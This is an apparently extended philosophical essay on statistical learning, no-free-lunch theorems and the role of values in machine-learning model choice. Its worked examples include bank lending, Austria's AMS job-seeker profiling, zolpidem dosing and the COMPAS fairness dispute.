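With the tuned trees, about 10 per cent of the 2018 predictions differed by at least 10 per cent between the two models, though accuracy barely changed. Predictions from the coarse trees differed less but were less accurate. The fine trees produced larger differences, with about the same accuracy as the tuned ones. Logistic regression gave volatile results. The differences were greater in smaller states.

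Researchers often describe good models on this dataset as close to Bayes-optimal, and Höltgen and Williamson conclude that even such models depend on which population one has in mind. The experiment supports this less firmly than they suggest. The four-year models had about four times as many records as their partners, so the pairs differed in both the amount of data and the period. Someone who believes in a true distribution would also expect models trained on different samples to disagree, and to disagree more when the models are flexible and the states are small, as Höltgen and Williamson found. Comparing pairs trained on two random halves of the 2017 records would show how much of the 10 per cent comes from sampling alone.

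In a more direct test, they trained models on random subsets of the 2014 records and tested them on later years. Performance fell with each year, which does not fit one fixed distribution for the whole period. A defender of a true distribution can posit a new one for every year and call the change "distribution shift". Höltgen and Williamson reply that if the rate for a profile is based on two or three people, the shift can be almost anything, so calling it that explains little.

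### Learning as a count of possible draws

If no distribution lies behind the data, it may be unclear why models work on new people. Adolphe Quetelet, a nineteenth-century Belgian statistician, faced a similar puzzle when he found that the number of crimes in a country hardly changed from year to year. He explained this stability with an "average man" who represented the nation. Höltgen and Williamson see the true distribution as a finer-grained successor to the average man, and argue that simple counting explains the stability just as well.

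If 20 borrowers, 10 of whom default, are split into two groups of 10, there are 184,756 ways to choose the first group. In 82 per cent of them, each group has four, five or six defaulters. With 200 borrowers, 100 of whom default, more than 99 per cent of the splits put between 40 and 60 defaulters in each group of 100, so the two groups have similar default rates in nearly every split. This calculation only counts splits and uses no probabilities.

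Höltgen and Williamson extend the idea to learning by adapting a proof by Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory. Take a population of *l* + *k* cases and choose *l* of them as training data, which leaves *k* for later. Let *h* be the VC dimension of the model class. For each model α in the class, write *v*(α) for its error rate on the training data and *u*′(α) for its error rate on the remaining cases. Finally, let μ stand for the share of all possible choices of training data that have some property. If *k* ≥ *l* > 2/ε, then

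μ[ sup |*u*′(α) − *v*(α)| > ε ] < 9 · (2*l*)^*h* / *h*! · e^(−ε²*l*/4)

where "sup" picks out the largest gap for any model in the class. Suppose the bank separates applicants by income and debts with a straight line, so that *h* is 3, and uses 10,000 of 20,000 people for training. Then in fewer than 3 of every 1,000 possible choices does any line have error rates on the two halves that differ by more than 12 percentage points. If *k* grows without limit, drawing without replacement becomes like drawing with replacement, and the key step of the proof turns into Vapnik's original.

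This version has the advantage that a bank can, at least in principle, observe both error rates in the theorem once the remaining people have repaid or defaulted, whereas it can never observe a model's risk under an abstract distribution.

But the theorem shows only that nearly all splits are harmless, and a bank has one split, between past and future, which was not chosen at random. If a recession begins next year, most of the defaulters may fall on one side. Höltgen and Williamson acknowledge that treating every possible draw as equally probable is an additional assumption. Without that assumption or a substitute, the bank has no reason to expect its own split to be harmless, and the yearly fall in performance on the income data suggests that splits by date often are not. Höltgen grants that a related theorem on calibration likewise helps only if there is "reason to believe that the sample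 is unbiased".

So the theorem removes the distribution but keeps the assumption that the future will resemble the past. That assumption is now about two groups of people, the new applicants and those in the bank's files, and the bank can compare their incomes and debts as soon as the new applications arrive.

### "Real chances" in Austria

Höltgen and Williamson think the choice of framework matters even if most of the mathematics carries over, because talk of true probabilities makes a model look like a discovery and hides the decisions behind it. Their main example is a system that Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed to sort job seekers. When the Ombud for Equal Treatment asked about the system, the AMS answered that it aimed for the highest possible objectivity, so that a prediction "follows the real chances on the labor market as far as possible".

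In *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) worked out from official documents what these predictions were. The system used logistic regression to predict two outcomes. Job seekers with more than a 66 per cent chance of at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months went into group A. Those with less than a 25 per cent chance of at least 180 days of work within two years went into group C. Everyone else went into group B, which was to receive the most support. The developers also divided job seekers into four populations, mainly by how complete their employment records were, and into twelve stages of unemployment. They used a separate model for each combination of outcome, population and stage, which made 96 models in total.

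The AMS chose the two periods, and the Austrian Ombudsman Board criticised the lack of any clear reason for them. According to the developers' first paper, the cut-offs maximised the share of successful job seekers that the model identified correctly plus the corresponding share of unsuccessful ones. The AMS later gave another reason, saying that it wanted mistakes to fall in group B so that fewer people would lose support through misclassification. That aim is defensible, but it depends on a judgment about which mistakes are worse, which could not have been derived from labour-market data.

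The inputs also involved choices. The models recorded health as a single yes-or-no answer for every kind of job. They counted care obligations only for women. The head of the AMS justified this by saying that such obligations had little effect on men's prospects. The models left out soft skills because these are hard to measure.

With 96 models, it is unclear what a job seeker's real chance could be. Even if true probabilities exist, there is a different one for each outcome and each set of inputs. The phrase "real chance" is therefore misleading whether or not true distributions exist. Such language is hard to avoid, though. Even Allhutter and colleagues, who sharply criticize the system, write that it "merely approximates the labor market's current state".

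Austria's data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020, before its planned national launch. The Federal Administrative Court overruled the authority on 1 September 2025. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court reasoned that the system did not make prohibited automated decisions because advisers kept full authority to override it. That reasoning does not depend on whether the scores matched anyone's real chances. The AMS won, but its head, Johannes Kopf, says in VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* that the agency had to delete everything in 2020 and will not revive the system.

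### Is the distribution a harmless idealisation?

A defender may say that all models are wrong and that science does well with assumptions everyone knows to be false. Höltgen himself quotes the philosopher Frank Ramsey on the theory that people maximise expected utility, which, like Newtonian mechanics, can "still be profitably used even though it is known to be false". The assumption of a data-generating distribution might be useful in the same way.

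Höltgen and Williamson anticipate this reply and answer it with a test taken from Cartwright. Extending a favourite theory to new problems is acceptable if there is good evidence it will work there, or if people know the drawbacks and can bear them. They think the assumption of a true distribution passes this test for gambling devices and random-number generators, and perhaps for many languages, whose patterns may be stable enough for models of text. For predictions about people, they think the drawbacks are serious and see no real benefit beyond convention.

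They probably underrate the benefit of assuming a distribution. It gives the bank a simple way to say that two defaults among three wealthy borrowers were a fluke, and to put a standard error on a test score. Sampling theory for finite populations can do much of this too, but most existing results, and most people's training, are in terms of distributions.

There is also little evidence that assuming a true distribution does harm. Höltgen and Williamson quote textbooks, research papers and the AMS to show how people talk, but they do not show that anyone who gave up the assumption would build better systems or explain them more fully. They also suspect that belief in individual risks leads people to overrate individual remedies, and they cite a study of a Wisconsin programme to prevent school dropout. The study found more promise in overcoming differences between school districts than in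 picking out pupils at risk within schools. That finding could be true whether or not each pupil has a true risk of dropping out.

How stable lending is compared with roulette is a matter of degree, and a bank can measure it by testing an old model on data from each later year and noting how fast it deteriorates. Höltgen and Williamson want more research of this kind, and say their proposal would change how models are evaluated more than how they are trained. Developers would have to explain how the people in the training data, the people in the validation data and the people who will receive the predictions are related. Careful developers already do this, even if they believe that a true distribution exists.

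### The lowest-loss model in a finite population

Even if Höltgen and Williamson are right, next year's 50,000 borrowers will still be a definite group of people, each of whom will repay or default. For any loss and any reasonable model class, some model will have the lowest average loss on that group. Höltgen and Williamson do not dispute this, and say the goal should be "to find a good model, not the true model".

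The lowest-loss model is of little use unless the class of models is restricted. If every borrower has a unique profile, a list of who defaulted makes no errors, but nobody can write it until the year is over. There can also be more than one lowest-loss model. When two borrowers share a profile and one defaults, predicting default and predicting repayment each produce one error. "Best" therefore has to mean best in a class, as in Sterkenburg and Grünwald's defence of the standard methods, and now also best for a named population.

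That makes the best model relative, which is not enough to make it ambiguous. Two towns can have different tallest residents without any doubt about who is tallest in either. Similarly, the best model for one year's borrowers may differ from the best model for ten years' borrowers, and the bank can remove the uncertainty by saying which group it means. If the stated goal is only "predict default", the best model is ambiguous because the goal doesn't specify a population. Choosing the inputs is harder, since specifying a population does not determine how to describe the people in it, but the bank can often compare models with different inputs by their accuracy on that population.

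The census experiment comes closer to ambiguity. The two models in each pair used the same inputs to predict incomes in 2018, and they scored about the same while disagreeing about many people. But this is another instance of Breiman's Rashomon effect, which believers in a true distribution can accept. According to Höltgen and Williamson, such believers see the disagreement as only an approximation problem, caused by small samples or a limited model class. Höltgen and Williamson themselves call it a fundamental conceptual issue, because they recognise no true probabilities that one model could match better than another.

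The two views treat a near-tie differently. Suppose that models A and B make 10,000 and 10,003 errors on next year's 50,000 borrowers. Someone who believes in a true distribution can say that the gap of three was luck, that B may have the lower true risk, and that further draws would show whether it does. On Höltgen and Williamson's view, there are no further draws from that population, so the three-error gap settles which model was better for that year.

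## The argument from no-free-lunch theorems to values

Some model will make the fewest errors on next year's 50,000 borrowers, but the bank has to choose its model before any of them has repaid or defaulted. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that past data cannot guide such a choice unless the learner adds assumptions of its own. The no-free-lunch theorems later extended his point, and the philosopher Ravit Dotan has used them to argue that choosing between hypotheses always involves values.

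Mitchell argues by counting possible models. Suppose a bank asks applicants three yes-or-no questions: whether they are under 30, self-employed and already in debt. That gives eight profiles. Suppose also, for simplicity, that people with the same profile all behave alike. A model labels each profile "repay" or "default", so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible models. If the bank's records cover six of the profiles, only four models fit all the records. On each of the two remaining profiles, two of these four models predict repayment and two predict default.

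Whatever the records contain, the models that fit them split evenly in their predictions for any missing profile. This would still be true with twenty questions and a million records. A learning algorithm that rules out only the models that the data contradict can therefore repeat what it has seen but cannot predict anything else. To generalise, it needs an inductive bias, such as a preference for models that use only one of the three questions.

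### Wolpert's theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved that no inductive bias is better than any other when performance is averaged in a certain way. He counted errors only on inputs absent from the training data. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) describes this measure as a tool for separating generalisation from recall of the training data.

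Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs, two labels and a loss of 1 for each error. Let *A* be any learning algorithm, *S* its training data and *A*(*S*) the model it returns. If the training data leave out at least one possible input, then

E[ *L*ₒ(*A*(*S*)) ] = 1/2

where *L*ₒ is the error rate on inputs outside *S*, and the expectation gives equal weight to every way in which inputs and labels could be related.

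The bank example shows why. The two unseen profiles can be labelled in four ways, and the table gives the error rates under each labelling for two models that fit the six known profiles equally well.

| True outcomes for the two profiles | Model predicting repay, repay | Model predicting repay, default |
|---|---|---|
| repay, repay | 0 | 1/2 |
| repay, default | 1/2 | 0 |
| default, repay | 1/2 | 1 |
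| default, default | 1 | 1/2 |
| **Average** | **1/2** | **1/2** |

The other two pairs of predictions give the same average. Each pair is perfect under one labelling, entirely wrong under another and half right under the remaining two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald work through the same case with the example of using a bowl of oatmeal's temperature, colour and smell to predict whether it will be tasty.

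Wolpert himself summarized the no-free-lunch theorems as "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". On this reading, choosing the learning algorithm that does best on held-out data has no more formal justification than choosing the one that does worst.

The result depends on the loss. Suppose models may predict any number from 0 (repay) to 1 (default), and the loss is the squared error. A model that always predicts 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 on every case, whereas one that always predicts 0 has an average loss of 0.5 over the four labellings. Under this loss, predicting 0.5 is better than guessing 0 or 1, even on Wolpert's average.

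### A version without the average

A weaker theorem does not require averaging over possible worlds. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David's 2014 textbook gives a version in which the training data cover no more than half of the possible inputs. For every learning algorithm, there is then some distribution on which its expected risk is at least one quarter, while another algorithm's risk is zero.

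The proof supposes that all inputs are equally common. The algorithm has to guess the labels of at least half of them, and on average over all possible labellings, half of those guesses are wrong, so its average risk is at least a quarter. At least one labelling must therefore give a risk of at least a quarter. The proof weights all labellings equally only to show that such a labelling exists, and it doesn't require them to be equally likely in practice.

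Twenty yes-or-no questions give 1,048,576 possible profiles, and 10,000 records cover less than 1 per cent of them. Whatever algorithm the bank uses, some conceivable pattern of defaults would make it wrong about more than 49 per cent of applicants. This is less alarming than it sounds, because an algorithm that succeeds on that pattern can be one that ignores the data and always returns the model that happens to be right.

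The weaker theorem also allows some algorithms to be better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite the philosopher Gordon Belot's results on predicting sequences. On some definitions of success, for any algorithm there is another that succeeds wherever the first does and in further situations too, so no algorithm is best.

### Dotan's argument

Philosophers of science call a value epistemic if they think it helps to find the truth. Thomas Kuhn's well-known list consists of accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Non-epistemic values are moral, social, political or practical. Nearly everyone agrees that these values influence which questions scientists study. The dispute is over whether they should also influence which answers scientists accept.

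Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, argues that they are essential to it. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, reconstructs the argument in three steps:

1. Predictive accuracy cannot favour one hypothesis over another unless we make assumptions about the problem.
2. To use other epistemic values, such as simplicity, we would have to justify them without appealing to accuracy, and it is doubtful that anyone can do so on purely epistemic grounds.
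3. Something has to supplement accuracy, and non-epistemic values are the natural candidates.

Suppose that borrowers with each of the six known profiles repaid. The simplest model predicts that everyone will repay, and the bank may prefer it for its simplicity. Dotan would ask why the bank should believe a simple model. If the bank answers that simple models tend to be more accurate, the table contradicts this, since this model is wrong half the time on average, just like its more complicated rival. If the bank adopts the model because it does not want to turn away people it knows nothing about, it has used a non-epistemic value.

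A theorem appeals to Dotan because earlier arguments for the role of values relied heavily on examples. Dotan's conference abstract, *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, describes two objections to those arguments. First, a case in which politics swayed a scientist may show only that scientists are imperfect. Second, the examples tend to come from practical or politically loaded fields, such as social science and environmental studies, so values might be irrelevant in more theoretical ones. Wolpert's theorem doesn't depend on human psychology or on any particular field. It covers every procedure that goes from data to a hypothesis, and would apply equally to a flawless reasoner studying distant galaxies. An argument based on it therefore avoids both objections, if it works.

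### Are equal weights neutral?

The average of one half comes from weighting all labellings equally, and many critics begin by questioning that weighting. Rao and colleagues pointed out in 1995 that equal weights describe a world in which nobody can learn anything. Whether borrowers with six different profiles have all repaid or borrowers with a million have, the chance that a borrower with the next profile will default is still one half.

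Giving every possible labelling equal weight also implies a strong belief about borrowers. With 1,000 profiles, more than 99 per cent of the possible labellings have between 450 and 550 profiles defaulting. Someone who considers all labellings equally likely should therefore be almost certain that about half of the profiles default, which few lenders would believe.

Wolpert replies that saying the real world is not uniform does not help unless one also says how it departs from uniformity. He averages over all the ways of weighting the labellings, instead of over the labellings themselves, and the algorithms again perform equally well on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this gives equal weight to every weighting, which needs justification as much as giving equal weight to every labelling did. They also see little reason to think that any objective distribution generates the learning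 problems we meet.

Wolpert now calls the theorems a mathematical tool and considers it a category error to read beliefs about the world into them. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it does not help Dotan, because a bank cannot work out how accurate to expect its models to be from theorems that make no assumption about which labellings are likely.

Wolpert also stresses that the theorems have exceptions, known as free lunches. For any sequence of outcomes, someone who always follows whichever of two forecasters has the better record so far will lose little if one proves far better than the other. So accuracy can favour some strategies without assumptions about the world. But the guarantee is only relative to the available forecasters, and Wolpert thinks such guarantees are weak when applied to actual science.

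Critics have a further objection, which is that equal weighting gives contradictory answers. It is an application of an old rule, the principle of indifference, which tells people with no reason to favour any possibility to give all of them the same probability. The trouble is that the possibilities can be divided up in different ways. Take a two-year loan to an applicant about whom an analyst knows nothing:

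| Possible outcomes | Probability of default |
|---|---|
| repays; defaults | 1/2 |
| repays on time; repays late; defaults | 1/3 |
| repays; defaults in year one; defaults in year two | 2/3 |

Default is the same event in every row, so an analyst who applies the rule to all three descriptions holds three incompatible opinions about it. The error rate in Wolpert's theorem also changes, from one half with two labels to two thirds with three.

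If Dotan makes no assumptions about the problem, she has no way to choose between the descriptions. If she says that one of them is correct, she has made an assumption, and she can no longer weight the problem's categories equally on the grounds that we know nothing about it. She could answer that choosing a description already involves values. Banks do choose their labels partly for business reasons, for example when they decide whether default means 60 or 90 days without payment. But that is a choice of what to predict, and it does not show that judging whether a given prediction is true requires values.

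In *Non-epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, Sikorski and Liu (2025) deny that the theorems give all hypotheses the same average expected error. The table of four labellings supports them. Suppose the bank thinks it 70 per cent likely that both unseen profiles repay, and gives the other three labellings 10 per cent each. The model that predicts two repayments then has an expected error of 0.2, and its rival 0.5. The two models have equal expected error only under special weights, which the theorem does not require the bank to adopt.

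### Robot scientists as a counterexample

Sikorski and Liu also use the example of a robot scientist, which *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Gower, Korovin and colleagues, 2024) defines as a system that joins AI to laboratory robotics so that it can test hypotheses with real experiments. Their example is the Robot Scientist that Ross King and colleagues presented in 2004, which can propose hypotheses, design and carry out experiments, and interpret the results. Sikorski and Liu argue that only epistemic values are involved in how it constructs and tests its hypotheses. If they are right about even one such system, non-epistemic values cannot be essential to all theory choice.

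Wolpert's theorems assume that the learner has a fixed set of data, but a robot scientist can collect more. The bank could do the same by lending to a few people with one of the two unseen profiles. If people with the same profile behave alike, this would cut the four possible labellings to two without appealing to values. Real problems have far too many possible inputs to test them all, so experiments can reduce the number of models that fit the data but seldom leave only one.

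The people who built the system filled whatever gap remains when they decided which hypotheses it could express and how much evidence it needed before rejecting one. Dotan can therefore reply that the design reflects their values, even if no values come up while the machine is running. Sikorski and Liu would have to show that the designers, too, had purely epistemic reasons for their choices. The robot makes it easier to see that those choices need examining, but it does not settle whether a belief about the subject matter is enough to fill the gap.

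### Assumptions that aim at accuracy

Sterkenburg argues that such a belief often is enough. In one example, which he adapts from the philosopher John Norton, a chemist finds that a sample of a salt has a certain crystal form and concludes that all samples of it do. One sample would normally be weak evidence, but the chemist also accepts Haüy's principle that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form. The chemist relies on the principle because it seems true, so the inference doesn't require any moral or political value.

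A bank can reason in the same way if it considers only models in which more debt never lowers the predicted risk of default. Its records do not prove this assumption. The bank makes it because it expects such models to predict better. Dotan's second step concerns where general virtues such as simplicity get their authority, if not from accuracy. Sterkenburg finds it unclear what it would mean for a local belief about debt to "reduce to accuracy". He thinks it more natural to say that a concern for accuracy motivates the assumption. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) also holds that machine learning needs conceptual or theoretical resources to get inference started, so theory is another candidate for filling the gap.

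Dotan could ask what supports the belief about debt. The answer would rely on earlier loans and further assumptions, which would need support themselves, and so on without end. This looks like Hume's problem of induction, though Dotan maintains that the theorems pose a different challenge from Hume's problem and from other forms of underdetermination. Sterkenburg regards the theorems as only a more precise statement of underdetermination. Mitchell's count supports this reading, since the data do not decide between the four surviving models.

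If the problem is that no assumption has an ultimate justification, values do not solve it. Wolpert's theorem covers every learning algorithm, including one that always picks the model with the least harmful consequences. That algorithm is also wrong half the time when averaged over the four labellings. This is consistent with Dotan's claim that, on such an average, all ways of choosing are "equally non-epistemic" and simplicity is no better than a random guess. If so, a value gives the bank a reason to use a model but no reason to think it is accurate. Many who defend choosing models by measured performance could accept this, since they already allow practical reasons to break ties.

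Dotan's dissertation, *The Social View of Evidence*, suggests another way for values to enter model selection. No algorithm predicts better than the rest on every problem, so any comparison has to be limited to certain problems, and which problems people care about depends on their priorities. She mentions that scientists used to test medication only on men, a habit she traces to women's political status. A method that did well in those trials was accurate for men, the patients researchers had chosen to study.

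This is a serious point about what "accurate" means, and it fits the earlier finding that "best" has to mean best for a named population. But the theorem still applies, because caring about certain cases is different from having a belief about them. Suppose the bank cares only about the first of its two unseen profiles. People with that profile may still repay or default, and any prediction about them is still wrong half the time, averaged over all labellings with equal weight. Similarly, a researcher who decides to study men does not learn from that decision how men will respond to a drug. To do better than chance, the bank needs some idea of which labellings are more likely, and it cannot get that from its priorities.

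### What the weaker theorem leaves standing

Dotan's argument does not depend on Wolpert's average. As Sterkenburg notes, she does not need the claim that all hypotheses are equally accurate, only the claim that data and a wish for accuracy are not enough without further assumptions. The weaker theorem establishes this. It assigns no probabilities to possible worlds, so neither the complaint about equal weights nor the three incompatible probabilities of default count against it.

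The change does more damage to her case against simplicity and the other epistemic virtues. On Wolpert's average, a preference for simple models looked worthless because it did no better than a preference for complex ones. The weaker theorem shows only that this preference fails badly in some possible situation. It may still have worked well in the situations lenders have actually faced, and if so, a bank can cite that record. The record would not prove that the preference will keep working, but it would be evidence about accuracy, independent of what the bank wants to be true.

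The argument then depends mostly on the claim that non-epistemic values are the natural supplement, which the theorem does not support. A proof that every learner needs assumptions does not show where people get them. They may come from beliefs about debt or crystals, from a wish to treat applicants kindly, or from the limits of the bank's computers. To show that values are always among the sources, Dotan would have to examine how people choose their assumptions in particular cases, and the theorem was supposed to make such evidence unnecessary.

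Sterkenburg thinks her inference is too quick but finds some truth in its conclusion, because practical considerations also affect which model class developers choose. One bank may use only short scorecards because its staff can check them by hand, while another may do so because longer ones have predicted no better in the past. Both could end up with the same scorecard from the same records.

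## The argument that the choice of a model always involves values

A bank may choose a short scorecard for a practical reason or because it believes a longer one would be no more accurate. Johnson (2024), in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that nobody can separate these two kinds of reasons, even in principle. In her view, social and moral values therefore help shape every machine-learning system used on people.

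Her claim goes beyond some familiar points. Almost everyone accepts that data can record past injustice and that firms design products to make money. Johnson sets all this aside and asks whether even a superhuman engineer with no worldly interests could design a value-free algorithm. (She uses "algorithm" for both the learning algorithm and the trained model.)

Johnson starts from the premise that facts alone never settle a general conclusion. The philosopher Louise Antony coined the term "Dragnet objectivity" for the belief that they do, after a 1950s television policeman who wanted "just the facts". People need what Johnson calls canons of inference to get from data to a prediction. These are any assumptions or standards, apart from the evidence, that narrow the possible conclusions to a manageable number. Inductive biases, loss functions and a preference for simple theories are all canons.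 Defenders of value-free science accept that scientists need canons, but ask them to use only epistemic ones, such as the standards on Kuhn's list, when deciding whether to accept a conclusion. Johnson replies that nobody can draw the line between epistemic and other standards, and that the risk of error brings in moral values anyway.

### Separating epistemic standards from other values

Johnson takes her argument about the line, known as the demarcation argument, from the philosopher Helen Longino, who drew on feminist work on science to write a rival to Kuhn's list. Longino's list is empirical adequacy, novelty, ontological heterogeneity (allowing for different kinds of things), complexity of interaction, applicability to human needs and diffusion of power. Some of these conflict with Kuhn's standards. For example, Kuhn wanted new theories to be consistent with accepted ones, but novelty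 requires them to differ. Feminists have a political reason to want novelty, because some accepted theories helped to oppress women. Longino argues that insisting on consistency is also a political position, because it helps to preserve those theories.

Johnson identifies two arguments. One, the justification argument, concerns how people defend a standard. If their reasons for preferring consistency to novelty are partly political, the choice involves values even if consistency is classed as an "epistemic" standard. Someone who defends the list of epistemic standards on epistemic grounds assumes what they are trying to prove, and any other defence must itself be defended. The argument also applies in machine learning when a developer chooses a linear formula because it is simple, or a more flexible model because it can treat different kinds of applicants differently. If asked why simplicity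 matters, the developer will probably mention what the model is for and where people will use it, which are partly social facts.

This argument seems to reach its conclusion too quickly. A researcher can favour consistency because the accepted theories have survived many tests, so a theory that contradicts them is probably wrong. If the accepted theories overlooked women, they are incomplete, which is an epistemic reason to look for new ones. Politics may explain who noticed the omission, but the evidence for it can still be ordinary evidence.

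Johnson prefers the constitutive argument, which is about what a standard amounts to in a particular setting. Her example is the sleeping drug zolpidem (Ambien). The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, after trials that ignored average differences in metabolism. Two decades later, researchers found that women had been taking nearly twice as much as they should, and that many still had enough in their bodies the next morning to make driving dangerous. Johnson says the original researchers applied the standard of simplicity by assuming as few kinds of patient as possible. In a society that treats men as the default, the simplest theory of patients is based on men, so a researcher who applies that standard passes on the society's values without having any opinion about the sexes.

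The medical facts are less clear than the example suggests. *Application of sex/gender-specific medicine in healthcare* confirms that women eliminate the drug more slowly, and that in 2013 the FDA recommended halving their starting dose to 5 milligrams. But *Gender differences in spontaneous adverse event reports associated with zolpidem* cites a later analysis that also found slower elimination in women, but no difference between the sexes in adverse reactions or effectiveness.

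Johnson is right that a preference for simplicity doesn't determine which differences researchers ignore, and that they may well ignore the ones their society ignores. Still, measurements of the drug in women's blood exposed the mistake about metabolism, and anyone who cared only about accuracy had a reason to take them. Social values may explain why researchers made the mistake, but a concern for accuracy was enough to correct it, so in this case, at least, social and epistemic values are easy to tell apart.

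The constitutive argument is more convincing for the loss function. Johnson points out that developers want it to match the real losses caused by wrong predictions, and those losses depend on how a society works. For example, refusing someone a loan does more harm in a town with one bank than in a town with ten.

### How strong the evidence has to be

The FDA had to recommend a dose on incomplete evidence. If it lowered the dose unnecessarily, some women would sleep badly, and if it wrongly left the dose unchanged, some might crash their cars. Trials can estimate how often each would happen, but not how many bad nights are as serious as one crash.

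The philosopher Richard Rudner based a general argument on this kind of problem in 1953. Since no amount of evidence proves a scientific hypothesis, scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. How sure they need to be, Rudner wrote, "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Johnson applies it to a program that distinguishes people from other shapes. An accuracy of 75 per cent would be tolerable for switching on office lights, but a self-driving car would need near-perfect accuracy.

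The philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000. She held that scientists run the same kind of risk when they choose methods and interpret data, well before they accept a hypothesis. She later added that they have a special duty of care because the public treats them as authorities. Johnson thinks this applies even more to software, since one program can affect far more people than one scientist's judgment.

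Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, locates inductive risk in the cost matrix that developers often write when building a classifier. This table gives a penalty for each combination of prediction and outcome. Correct predictions usually have no penalty, and the developers choose the penalties for the two kinds of error. The learning algorithm then looks for the model with the lowest total penalty, so different penalties can produce different models from the same data.

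The penalties also affect the choice between finished models. Suppose a hospital tests two cancer-screening models, E and F, on 10,000 people, of whom 200 have cancer.

| | False alarms | Missed cancers | Cost if both errors count 1 | Cost if a miss counts 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model E** | 100 | 50 | 150 | 300 |
| **Model F** | 50 | 90 | 140 | 410 |

F is better if the two errors are equally bad, and E is better if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. The models tie when a miss is 1.25 times as bad. So the hospital only has to decide whether missing a cancer is more than 1.25 times as bad as calling a healthy person back for more checks, not exactly how much worse it is. This value judgment is easy, because nearly everyone would say that it is.

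Equal penalties still involve a value judgment, because they treat a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm. Karaca points out that they also make useless models look good when a condition is rare. A model that classified all 10,000 people as healthy would be 98 per cent accurate, compared with 98.5 per cent for E and 98.6 per cent for F.

However, choosing between two models requires a value judgment only when each is better on one kind of error. If a third model missed fewer cancers than E and also raised fewer false alarms, it would be better than E whatever the penalties for the two errors.

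Karaca also argues that values play a smaller role than Douglas thinks. Anyone can count E's 50 misses by comparing its predictions with the patients' diagnoses, whatever their own values. Deciding whether 50 misses are acceptable for the intended use does require values. Karaca treats the choice of a suitable performance metric as purely epistemic too, which is harder to accept. Accuracy is a poor metric for cancer screening mainly because a miss is worse than a false alarm, which is again a judgment about how bad each kind of error is.

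### Fairness between groups with different base rates

Errors can also fall unevenly on different groups, and a model that treats the groups equally in some respects may have to treat them unequally in others. Suppose a court uses a model to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend, in two groups of 1,000 defendants each. The share who reoffend (the base rate) is 50 per cent in group X and 30 per cent in group Y. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people the model flags do reoffend (a precision of 0.6), and the model fails to flag 40 per cent of those who reoffend (a miss rate of 0.4).

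| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the model flags | 300 | 180 |
| Other people the model flags | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| **False-positive rate** | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 ≈ 17% |

The false-positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who do not reoffend. A harmless member of group X is more than twice as likely to get a flag as a harmless member of group Y, even though precision and miss rate are the same for both groups. For a base rate *p*, precision *v* and miss rate *m*, the general relation is

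false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

If two groups have the same *v* and *m* but a different *p*, their false-positive rates must differ, except in extreme cases such as perfect prediction. If a developer cut the rate in group X to 17 per cent and kept the miss rate at 0.4, precision in that group would rise to about 78 per cent. A flag would then be stronger evidence against a member of X than against a member of Y. No model can therefore be "unbiased" in all three senses. Johnson cites proofs of such results by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues, both from 2016, and notes that these results apply equally to human judges' decisions.

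The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe (now Equivant) that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Judges across the United States use it for decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years, and counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these results:

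| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| Miss rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Critics who looked at the top two rows saw a program that was too harsh on black defendants and too lenient on white ones. Its defenders could point to the bottom row, where defendants with high scores were about equally likely to reoffend in both groups. In ProPublica's data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so COMPAS could not have equalised all three measures without perfect predictions.

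According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a processing error raised the overall rate of reoffending in the data from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The error affects precision but has little effect on false-positive and miss rates, so it doesn't account for the gaps that the critics complained about.

Johnson sees the dispute as another case of inductive risk. People who want equal false-positive rates think that wrongly labelling a black defendant as dangerous is harmful enough that courts should demand stronger evidence before making such predictions, or stop making them. Supporters of COMPAS reply that judges without it would probably make more biased decisions. Because both sides are arguing about harm, Johnson concludes that the choice between fairness criteria has to involve values. This is the strongest part of her case, because with more data courts could estimate the three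 rates more precisely but would still have to decide which of them to equalise.

Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, warn against assuming that only moral values can resolve such conflicts. They cite Beigang, who used causal inference to modify two of the competing fairness criteria so that a model can satisfy both. That would remove the conflict for people who accept the modified criteria. Whether those criteria still express what people wanted from the originals is partly a moral question.

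### Jeffrey's reply

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in 1956 by denying that it is a scientist's job to accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose scientists have to say whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus, when a doctor wants to give it to a child and a vet wants to give it to a monkey. A standard of proof strict enough for the child may be needlessly strict for the monkey. If the scientists instead report the probability that the vaccine is safe, the doctor and the vet can each weigh the consequences for themselves.

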